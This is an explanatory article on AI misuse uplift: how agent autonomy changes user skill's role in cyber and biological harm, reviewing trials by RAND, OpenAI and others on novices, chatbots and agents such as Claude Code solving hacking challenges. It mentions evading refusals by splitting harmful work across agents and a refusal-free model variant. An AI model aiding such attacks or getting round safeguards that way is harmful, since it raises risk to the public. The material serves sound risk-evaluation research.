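# Does greater AI autonomy make misuse uplift depend less on the human user?

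## What is misuse uplift, and why has it depended on the user?

Misuse uplift is the help that an AI system gives a person who wants to cause harm, beyond what that person could do without it. Researchers study it mainly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the major AI developers have safety policies that tie a model's release to these risks. The comparison with an unaided person matters because alarming text from a model adds nothing for a would-be attacker who could find the same text with a search engine.

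In the first years of this research, AI systems mostly gave advice, and how much the advice helped depended on who received it. Newer systems also run software, place orders and correct their own mistakes. If the user of such a system has to supply only a goal and some money, the user's skill might no longer matter.

Definitions of uplift generally compare what people can do with AI to what they can do without it, but they differ over which people count. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Amazon's measurement scheme, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), counts only the gain to people who are not experts in the field. According to *Principles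 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the American research institute RAND uses the word more broadly, for any improvement in human performance that comes with AI access, while the British government's AI safety institute ties it to what bad actors might do. The same paper reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses it for differences between versions of a model, although OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) clearly applied it to people.

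As a harmless example, suppose a beginner has to repair a web server that won't start. Her chance of fixing it with a search engine and the manuals is the baseline. Her chance with an AI system's help, which is usually higher, is the assisted success. Uplift is assisted success minus baseline. If someone instead gives the AI system the goal and the login it needs, then lets it work alone, its chance of fixing the server is the agent-alone success. The human contribution is assisted success minus agent-alone success, or how much the beginner's involvement adds to the AI system's chance of success.

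In an invented example, 20 of 100 beginners repair the server unaided, 70 of 100 repair it with the AI system, and the system alone succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts. Uplift is then 50 percentage points (70 − 20), and the human contribution is 10 (70 − 60). The human contribution can also be negative, if enough beginners distrust the system's correct repairs and undo them.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Many studies leave out the AI-alone condition, so researchers can't tell whether a good result came from collaboration or from a person passing on the model's answer.

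They also prefer to express uplift as a ratio, assisted performance divided by unaided performance, whereas the definition above uses a difference. The choice affects which user seems to gain more. A beginner who goes from 1% to 10% has a ratio of 10 and a difference of 9 points, while an expert who goes from 50% to 90% has a ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 40 points. If a user has no chance of succeeding unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning sign in itself, because the AI system has made an incapable person capable. The difference stays finite and allows direct comparison between users, so it suits a question about how much the user matters.

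### What the user had to supply

A chatbot takes a message and returns text, which has no further effect until a person acts on it. An agent is an AI model that is connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and runs in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. The software that provides the tools, memory and loop is called the scaffold. In the server example, the beginner has to type the command that a chatbot suggests and copy the error message back into the chat, whereas an agent runs the command, reads the error and tries something else itself.

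*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, likewise distinguishes chatbots, which often cause harm when a user acts on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly. To be included, a system had to accept a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and have write access to a computer. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with such tools attached, so a chat interface no longer means that a product can only produce text.

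The difference shows up in what a harmful project requires of the person behind it. Gupta and colleagues say a model might reduce a non-expert's need for time, skill, judgment and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by practice and seldom write down. A project needs these at several points.

| Part of the project | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The user chooses | The user chooses |
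| Planning | The chatbot drafts; the user asks the right questions and fits the answers together | The agent breaks the goal into steps and revises them as it goes |
| Obtaining materials | The user finds and buys them, with advice | The agent can download software and order online; a person supplies accounts and receives physical goods |
| Carrying out the steps | The user does the work | The agent does whatever software can do; manual work needs a person or a machine under the agent's control |
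| Troubleshooting | The user notices the fault, describes it and tries the suggested fix | The agent reads the fault from its tools and tries again |
| Judging whether it worked | The user judges, perhaps with advice | The agent can judge where the result reaches it as data |
| Paying | The user pays | The user provides the money; the agent may be able to spend it |

The right-hand column lists what an agent can attempt. How often it succeeds has to be measured, and success rates may differ greatly between computer work and laboratory work. OpenAI suggested early on, as a hypothetical, that a model with access to a cloud lab (a laboratory that runs experiments on remote instruction) might carry out some steps of a biological project by itself.

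A chatbot leaves nearly every row at least partly to the user, and most of those rows require skill. The user has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer, do the work and describe what went wrong well enough to get a useful reply. Two people with the same chatbot can therefore get very different results. User dependence is the degree to which a quantity such as assisted success varies with the user.

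The user chooses the goal in both columns. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the related point that an AI system's capability is value-neutral and becomes dangerous only through a person's intentions and actions. On that view, misuse always involves a person. But wanting to cause harm takes no skill, and people worry that agents could help someone who has the motive and nothing else.

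### Why the first trials recruited people

A model that can only advise has no effect on a project until someone takes the advice. The first researchers who tried to measure uplift therefore had to recruit people for uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI system with people who do not.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran an early uplift trial for RAND, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious actors and had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet. The other eight also had one of two large language models (LLMs), which they could use only through a chat interface. Experts then scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. Teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64), and no team's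 plan reached the satisfactory range. The trial tested only planning and used models from the summer of 2023.

What a team's members brought with them seemed to matter more than what the chatbot added. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and despite having a model they came last and third from last of all fifteen teams. The third was highly experienced with LLMs but had no biological or operational background, and it scored highest. Judging by the chat logs and interviews, it did well because it read the scientific literature carefully, not because of its skill with LLMs. It had also worked on a later schedule and skipped the formal review that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. With only one team of this type and two of the other, the result is a hint at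 best.

OpenAI published its own trial the same month, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 participants at student level. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with its browsing and data-analysis tools switched off. OpenAI said it used people because a model often gives better information when a person tailors the prompts, corrects mistakes and follows up. An automated quiz would have missed some of what a determined user could get from the model. The participants were therefore both the people whose gain OpenAI wanted to measure and the means of drawing out the model's abilities.

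GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The difference between the gains may not be due to expertise, because only the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI also warned against comparing the two groups, because its students were older and better educated than it had intended.

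Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cautioned against treating either trial as conclusive. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Their position is much more alarmed than the one RAND published in 2024, but it still concerns guidance that a person has to follow.

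### How far the user's part can shrink

People can divide work with an AI in many ways, from doing everything themselves with occasional advice to typing one sentence and walking away. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort these arrangements into five levels by the user's role. Their running example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the same model and tools at every level.

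- As an operator, the user plans the work and directs it throughout. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report or completes a line of code when asked.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan and divides the tasks with the agent, perhaps keeping the data analysis and handing over the reading. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- As a consultant, the user answers questions. The agent plans and works over long stretches, and comes back for preferences, expert knowledge and general direction.
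- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence on the work.

The scale measures how involved the user is, which is not quite the same as how skilled the user must be. An operator has to know the field, and a consultant may have to answer expert questions about it. An approver may only need to enter a password and agree to what the agent proposes. For misuse, the step from consultant to approver probably matters most, because the user can then nominally take part without expertise. Further up the scale, the user's involvement may even be a negative human contribution, in the terms used above. Feng and colleagues suggest that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, intervention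 can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined job. So a product that keeps asking for approval may not need its user's judgment. They compare two agents that try to earn money, one fully autonomous and one that stalls until its user approves a step. Only the first would pass a test that allows no user, but the two carry similar risks if the second lacks only a simple approval. It would also be a mistake to infer capability from autonomy, since an agent can run for hours without asking anything and still fail at its task.

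They therefore propose starting an agent with no help and adding user involvement round by round until it passes a set standard. This finds the least a person has to contribute, regardless of what input the product prompts the user for.

In the server example, greater autonomy could make assisted success depend less on the user. It would not remove the difference in baselines, because a trained administrator will repair more servers unaided than a beginner however good agents become. Agent-alone success doesn't depend on a particular user to begin with. If the agent plans, acts and corrects itself, a beginner and an expert who give it the same goal should succeed about equally often, and the human contribution should shrink towards zero for both. Uplift may still differ between them, because it subtracts each person's own baseline. The test, in both the experiments and the real cases, is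 whether assisted success varies less between users as the agent takes over more of the work.

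## If an agent does all the work, is uplift a property of the model?

Not for users in general, because their baselines differ however good the agent is. Write *h* for the user and *m* for the AI system. Uplift is then

U(h,m) = A(h,m) − B(h)

where A is assisted success and B is the baseline. The user appears in both terms, and an agent can level out only A.

### Three users and one task

In this invented example, someone has to recover a company's corrupted database. The novice has never run a database, the technician looks after office computers, and the expert recovers databases for a living. The ratio in the table is assisted success divided by the baseline.

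| | Baseline | Success with chatbot | Uplift | Ratio | Success with agent | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 | 80% | 79 points | 80 |
| Technician | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 2.25 | 82% | 62 points | 4.1 |
| Expert | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 1.21 | 88% | 18 points | 1.26 |
| Highest minus lowest | 69 points | 80 points | 21 points | 3.8 | 8 points | 61 points | 78.7 |

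The expert is 17 times as likely as the novice to recover the database with the chatbot, but only 1.1 times as likely with the agent. Skill barely affects success with the agent, yet the spread in uplift nearly triples, from 21 points to 61.

This happens because the gap in uplift between two people equals the gap in their assisted success minus the gap in their baselines. The expert's baseline is 69 points above the novice's. With the chatbot, the expert's assisted success is 80 points higher, so the expert's uplift is 11 points larger than the novice's (80 − 69). The agent shrinks the gap in assisted success to 8 points but doesn't change the baselines, so the expert's uplift is 61 points smaller (8 − 69).

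An agent can't give users with different baselines both the same success rate and the same uplift. If it brought every user to the same success rate, their uplift would vary by as much as their baselines do, which is 69 points here. If it added the same number of points to each user's chance of success, the expert would stay as far ahead of the novice as before.

Assisted success is agent-alone success plus the human contribution. Suppose agent-alone success is 80%. The human contribution is then 0 points for the novice, 2 for the technician and 8 for the expert. Uplift is assisted success minus the baseline, so for the expert it is 80 + 8 − 70 = 18 points.

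Vaccaro and colleagues propose a related measure, the synergy ratio, which divides assisted performance by the better of the person's and the AI's solo performances. A ratio above 1 means the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Here it would be 1.0 for the novice, about 1.03 for the technician and 1.1 for the expert. The novice adds nothing to the agent's work but still has by far the largest uplift.

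An average over users can hide all this. If 90 of an agent's 100 users are novices, 9 are technicians and 1 is an expert, average uplift is 77 points. If 10 are novices, 20 are technicians and 70 are experts, average uplift is only 33 points, even though average assisted success is slightly higher, at 86% rather than 80%. A developer who reports a single uplift figure for an agent therefore has to say which users it describes.

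### How the choice of measure changes the story

With the chatbot, the technician gains most in percentage points and the novice gains most by ratio. The chatbot makes novices five times as likely to succeed, although 95 in 100 of them still fail. With the agent, the novice gains most on both measures, and uplift varies far more between users on both than it did with the chatbot.

A measure based on failures gives the opposite trend. It divides each user's chance of failing with the AI system by their chance of failing without it. With the chatbot, the results are 0.96 for the novice, 0.69 for the technician and 0.50 for the expert. With the agent, they are 0.20, 0.23 and 0.40. The gap between the highest and lowest falls from 0.46 to 0.20, so by this measure the agent helps its users more evenly than the chatbot. Someone who thinks uplift is becoming a property of the AI system could reasonably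 cite these figures.

Medical statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses trial data on drugs that lower blood pressure to prevent strokes. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in both low-risk and higher-risk people, which makes the benefit look like a fixed property of the drugs. But the risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the low-risk group and by 8 in the higher-risk group, so a doctor would have to treat 167 low-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but only 13 higher-risk patients.

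Which measure stays constant depends on how the treatment works. Colnet and colleagues study a mathematical model inspired by Russian roulette, in which the failure-style ratio stays constant and the difference does not. A round with one bullet in six chambers cuts each player's chance of surviving the year by a sixth. This adds about 17 percentage points to the risk of death for someone whose risk is otherwise 1%, but only 5 points for someone whose risk is already 70%, because most such people would have died anyway.

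An agent might work similarly. Suppose it succeeds in 80% of cases regardless of the user, the user also makes a separate attempt, and the two attempts fail independently. The user then fails only if both attempts do, so the agent cuts every user's chance of failure to a fifth. With the agent, the novice would succeed about 80% of the time, the technician 84% and the expert 94%, which are uplifts of 79, 64 and 24 points. The expert in the table reaches only 88%, which could mean that the expert and the agent tend to fail on the same databases.

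Even when the failure ratio is the same for every user, it is just the agent's failure rate when working alone. We can describe that consistency without the concept of uplift. For misuse, the number of additional successful attempts usually matters more, and it depends on the difference between the success rates with and without the agent. In the table, 100 novices who each make one attempt gain 79 successes from the agent, while 100 experts gain 18.

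Colnet and colleagues also find that the difference is generally easier to carry over from the people in a trial to another population, because researchers have to adjust for fewer characteristics. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it allows comparison between studies that score performance on different scales. That is a fair reason, but it matters less when every study reports a chance of success.

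### Users who start near zero

The best case for calling uplift a property of the AI system concerns people who could not do the task at all without it. If the baseline is zero, uplift equals assisted success, and if the baseline is merely small, the two differ by exactly that small amount. Take two novices with baselines of 0.1% and 1%, who both reach 80% with the agent. Their uplifts are 79.9 and 79 points. (Their ratios are 800 and 80, so the ratio separates them by a factor of ten although their prospects are almost identical.)

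For the most technically demanding kinds of harm, most people probably have almost no chance of succeeding without AI. These are the people many safety policies call novices. If an agent brings all of them to the same success rate and they contribute nothing themselves, then because their baseline is near zero, their uplift is roughly the agent's success rate when working alone, regardless of which of them is asking.

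Both conditions are necessary. With a chatbot, a low baseline also makes uplift nearly equal to assisted success, but one beginner might go from zero to a 2% chance of success and another from zero to 15%, because the second is more patient or better at following instructions. Their uplift would depend on the user even though their baselines were identical. With an agent, assisted success might become the same for both.

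Novices don't always have a low baseline, either. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot experiment in which people without laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure. Three of the five who had only the internet completed it within two attempts, as did four of the five who also had a chatbot. Taken at face value, that is an assisted success rate of 80% and an uplift of 20 percentage points. The groups were tiny, and staff helped participants who got stuck, so the true rates could be quite different, but an untrained person's baseline can plainly be far above zero on some tasks.

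The paper recommends choosing tasks that few or no unaided participants can finish, since a high baseline leaves little room for uplift to appear. That is sensible if the aim is to detect an effect, but it also means that uplift will be close to the assisted success rate partly because of the choice of task. The paper also calls uplift "not well defined" and says that it becomes clearer once researchers specify the attacker's motives and resources.

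The baseline can also change. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend assessing the additional risk from releasing a model against both existing models and older technology. Suppose a free agent that anyone can use already gives the novice a 75% chance of recovering the database. If that agent counts as an ordinary tool, the novice's baseline is 75%, and a new agent that reaches 80% provides only 5 points of uplift. If the free agent disappears, the new agent provides 79 points again, even though it hasn't changed.

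When an agent needs only the goal, uplift for people who could not otherwise do the task is close to the agent's success rate when working alone. Uplift for the technician or the expert still depends heavily on what they could already do. Even for people who could not otherwise do the task, uplift is a property of the *model* only if the agent's success rate when working alone is one too.

### What has the property?

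A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, meaning that a thing would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. An agent's success rate is similar, because it concerns what would happen if someone gave the agent a goal. A disposition is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing itself, so that an exact copy would have it anywhere, and extrinsic if it also depends on the surroundings. A key's power to open a particular front door looks extrinsic, because changing the lock removes that power without changing the key.

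Philosophers disagree about whether extrinsic dispositions exist. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that they do, and gave a definition and six examples. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects her definition, partly because an object would intuitively keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. According to Park, David Lewis, George Molnar and Mark Johnston had earlier held that all dispositions are intrinsic. Someone who agrees with them could say that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain shape, and that it keeps this power whatever the locksmith does.

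An AI model consists of an architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Identical copies of the weights can have very different success rates depending on how they are run. Suppose one copy recovers 80% of databases when its scaffold gives it a command line, access to the company's backups and several hours to work. With only a few minutes, the same weights might recover 30%. If they could read the database but not change it, they would recover none. The novice's uplift falls from 79 points to 29 and then to zero, although the novice and the weights stay the same.

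On McKitrick's view, agent-alone success could be an extrinsic disposition of the model. On Park's view, it would be more natural to treat it as an intrinsic disposition of a larger system that includes the weights, scaffold, tools and target. The success rate can't be determined from the weights alone on either view, so the argument about uplift doesn't depend on which one is right.

The philosopher David Lewis allowed that a disposition can belong to a pair of things. In *Finkish Dispositions*, he considered a disc that would look yellow to him if he and the disc came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the system made up of both has the disposition. He thought that in simple cases it makes no difference which we say.

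The case of a user with a chatbot is probably less simple, because the user learns from the chatbot and so changes while using it. Lewis's paper is about cases of this kind, where bringing the parts together may alter their dispositions. Another example is a monitoring system that suspends an account at the first harmful request, since the agent loses its power to help as soon as someone tries to use that power.

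The weights still matter. *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* (2010) distinguishes whether a disposition is intrinsic from whether its causal basis is intrinsic. The causal basis is whatever makes the thing behave as it does, such as the structure that makes a glass fragile. If a developer puts much weaker weights into the same scaffold and the success rate falls sharply, the original weights were a large part of the causal basis, even though they didn't determine the rate by themselves.

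### Capability and success in use

One objection is that researchers routinely ascribe capabilities to models and seem to mean something by it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give an account of what they could mean. They identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of text fragments and scores every possible next fragment. They treat the scaffold, the content filters and the wording of the prompt as background conditions. On their account, a model can do a task if there are *some* background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

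"Trying" here means that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is aimed at the task. It implies nothing about intentions. If a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, a tester can change one of the numbers to see whether the answer changes, then reword the original question to see whether the answer stays the same. A model that was told to say 57 whatever the question will fail the first check, and one that passes both is probably adding.

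Harding and Sharadin think a capability should persist in poor conditions. They imagine a man who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries and does not lose this ability in bad light. By the same reasoning, a model that could recover databases with a good scaffold still has that capability with a bad one. This seems a perfectly good sense of "capability", and it makes the capability a property of the model.

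Uplift depends on agent-alone success, which varies with the conditions a user actually gets, whereas Harding and Sharadin's definition concerns what a model can do under some favourable set of conditions. Refusals can make the two differ widely. Suppose an agent refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, attempts the other ten and succeeds at eight. Harding and Sharadin's test excludes the refusals, because those outputs were not directed at the task, and gives a success rate of 80%, though they would also warn that ten attempts is weak evidence. Agent-alone success is 8%. A novice who makes one request and starts from a baseline of 1% therefore gets an uplift of about 7 points instead of 79.

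Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a *user* can do it with the model. They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to make malware with a model that can't make it itself. They also describe deployment-specific abilities, which are tested by holding fixed everything that users cannot change. On a commercial website, that might leave only the prompt to vary. Testing this way comes much closer to what is needed to estimate uplift, because it includes the filters and tools that users will encounter.

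One could instead define "model" more broadly. Harding and Sharadin suggest that it makes sense to count scaffolding as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. A company that sells an agent only with its own scaffold could then say that the scaffold's effects are properties of its model. But budgets, permissions and targets would still differ between customers.

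The target matters even to people who treat capability as a hidden property of the system. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) takes this approach and predicts success from two separate factors, the system's level of capability and the demands of each task. The same agent may recover nearly every database that has a recent backup but almost none of those without one. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, add that a test score never measures capability directly and that interpreting it requires a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. In their experiments, the reported performance could depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions.

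Scaffolds make it especially hard to show that a model *cannot* do something. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that added software and better prompting can raise performance without changing the underlying model, and that performance in practice depends partly on how well the user instructs the system. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise list scaffolding, extra computing power, specialised further training and users' practice with the system among the factors that could increase uplift. A low success rate in one setting may therefore reflect the setting more than the model's weights.

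Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with few exceptions, one can't even ask whether an AI system is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to harmful web pages. The email may look like ordinary business correspondence, and a model that writes only the email is not given the linked page. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to place a safeguard in the model itself. The two positions are compatible because a safeguard in the weights can lower the success rate in many settings even if that rate still depends on the setting.

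Agents weaken part of the phishing argument. An agent that carried out a whole fraud would have much more of the context than a chatbot that only drafted a message, so the model would have a better chance of recognising the purpose and refusing. But an attacker could also divide the work between several agents and give each one only a harmless part. In either case, uplift would still depend on tools, budget and target.

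Uplift comes closest to being a property of the model when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and choose the scaffold, so the relevant measure becomes the highest success rate a given person can reach, rather than the rate in the developer's product. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's question of whether favourable conditions exist at all. But finding those conditions may take skill, which would again give experts an advantage over novices, at least until someone shares a scaffold that works without adjustment.

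## What happened when agents took over tasks that people with chatbots had struggled with?

How much the user's skill matters depends partly on how well an AI system performs without help. Several research teams have compared people who had access to AI with the AI alone, and the people often did worse.

### Novices with a model, and the model alone

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for biology in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They worked mainly at Scale AI, which produces tests and training data for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, and involved questions and code but no laboratory work.

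The 57 participants were novices, meaning they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the coding tasks, usually one each, and each person worked either with AI or without it. There were eight sets of tasks, and participants had 13 hours for the longest task. People with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

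After statistical adjustment, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give around that number, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so at 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The chance of a right answer was therefore about 3.6 times as high with AI, a gain of 13 percentage points. When a treatment improves the chance of success, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the two chances, and the difference grows as success becomes more common.

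The researchers also tested models without people. The last column below is a rough version of the human contribution.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | −0.239 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 | −0.183 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) | +0.002 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) | +0.171, +0.067 |

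On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half of what a model could score by itself. A model alone could beat experts who had only the internet (0.325), but novices using models could not. The model-only scores for the first two tests apparently come from the best single model, which would make the gaps look wider than an average across models would.

By contrast, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, people using chatbots did better than the models alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is more useful on open-ended tasks, but there are also more mundane explanations. The study used only 18 tasks from the exam, with one participant each, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants found the exact questions online. Participants also had up to four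 hours and internet access, whereas the models answered from a single prompt.

Most of these tests prompted the model only once, so it couldn't look anything up or try again. Its score probably understates what an agent could do. If so, the human contribution on the molecular biology test was even more negative than the table shows.

AI access didn't always help. On the longest task, a multi-part virology problem, people scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so the people without AI already had much of what a model could have found for them.

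Zhang and colleagues think that novices may have fallen short of the models partly because of under-reliance, which means trusting a model less than its accuracy warrants. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices have little knowledge of the field to check answers against, so they may pick the wrong answer when two models disagree, or give up a correct one because of something on a website. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but this is only an association, and people may have deferred more on questions where the models' answers were clearer.

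The researchers also suspect that participants never got the best available answers out of the models. A person who prompts a model poorly or trusts its answers too little would score lower than the model does alone, and the biology results don't show how much each problem contributed.

### Where people lose the right answer

A large medical trial does separate these two problems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of a patient's symptoms. They asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their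 own knowledge.

When given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. People without a model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people using one. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than people without a model.

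On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. So about 26 percentage points of accuracy were lost before the person received a correct suggestion, and at least another 34 were lost between the suggestion and the person's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Users also chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, 34% of which were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%.

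An agent could avoid part of this loss, but only if it can get the information itself, for example by reading a server's error log. A medical chatbot depends on the patient's account unless it has access to measurements or records. The trial also used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about what the patient has left out.

### RAND's hacking challenges

In a hacking exercise, nearly all the relevant information is on computers. RAND has run two studies on the same set of exercises, the first with people who used chatbots and the second with an agent.

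*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with people, which the British government's AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted practice attacks on computer networks, operating systems and flawed software. Half of them had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exercises formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a complete attack.

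AI made little measurable difference to how many people finished a chain. Most uplift estimates were not statistically significant at any skill level, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds.

Aguirre and colleagues see this as a possible sign of skill-levelling, in which AI helps the least skilled people most, but they call the evidence limited. If the estimates are right, AI narrowed the gap between novices and technical participants by 13 points but didn't close it. Only about 78 people had AI, and dividing them by skill leaves groups so small that chance could produce a difference of this size or hide a real one.

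Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but didn't make them better at every later step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both leave out everyone who failed.

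Refusals were also an obstacle. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. Zhang and colleagues found far fewer such problems in biology, where about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. They inferred this from what participants wrote about their work, so the figure may miss refusals that participants didn't mention.

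In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while the people in the trial had been given eight hours. All the challenges together cost less than US$20. The researchers wrote simple prompts without any meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only to work around processes that had hung.

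Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without cyber expertise. If an agent does solve all of them from a layperson's instructions, an expert has no failures left to prevent and can at best match the layperson's result.

### What changed between the two studies

However, no novice ran the agent. The researchers knew the challenges, knew they could be solved, and could tell whether a process had frozen or was just slow. They kept cyber knowledge out of the prompts, which removed what was probably their main advantage. A novice might still struggle with the installation, although Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with that. For these challenges, the difference between a researcher and a novice is probably small, but nobody has measured it.

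The result also doesn't fully show how an agent would do against a fresh target. One model built on progress another model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money, so some of the times and costs may be too low for an attack from scratch. The targets also had no administrator watching for intruders or shutting them out. RAND's researchers say future tests need active defenders. The tests also don't measure what real attackers experience.

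A bigger difficulty is that the re-test changed both the models and the setup, from 2025 models in a chat window to 2026 models in an agent. The people in the trial might have failed because they had to carry out the steps themselves, or because the models weren't yet good enough. Refusals also slowed the people down, and may have affected an agent with newer models differently.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding the model fixed. It studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university, in which teams broke into practice systems to recover hidden strings of text. The 17 challenges were new, so a model couldn't have seen the solutions in its training data. Of the 95 contestants, 41 took part in the study and could use a chat assistant with three Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and the weaker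 Haiku 3.5. The researchers tested four agents with the same three models on the same challenges.

The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, enough for third place.

People using the assistant often did little that a scaffold couldn't do. They usually pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, the typical user ran it and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and users rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. An expert who reviewed some of the logs thought users were mostly acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. They were slower than software would be and often left out details the model needed.

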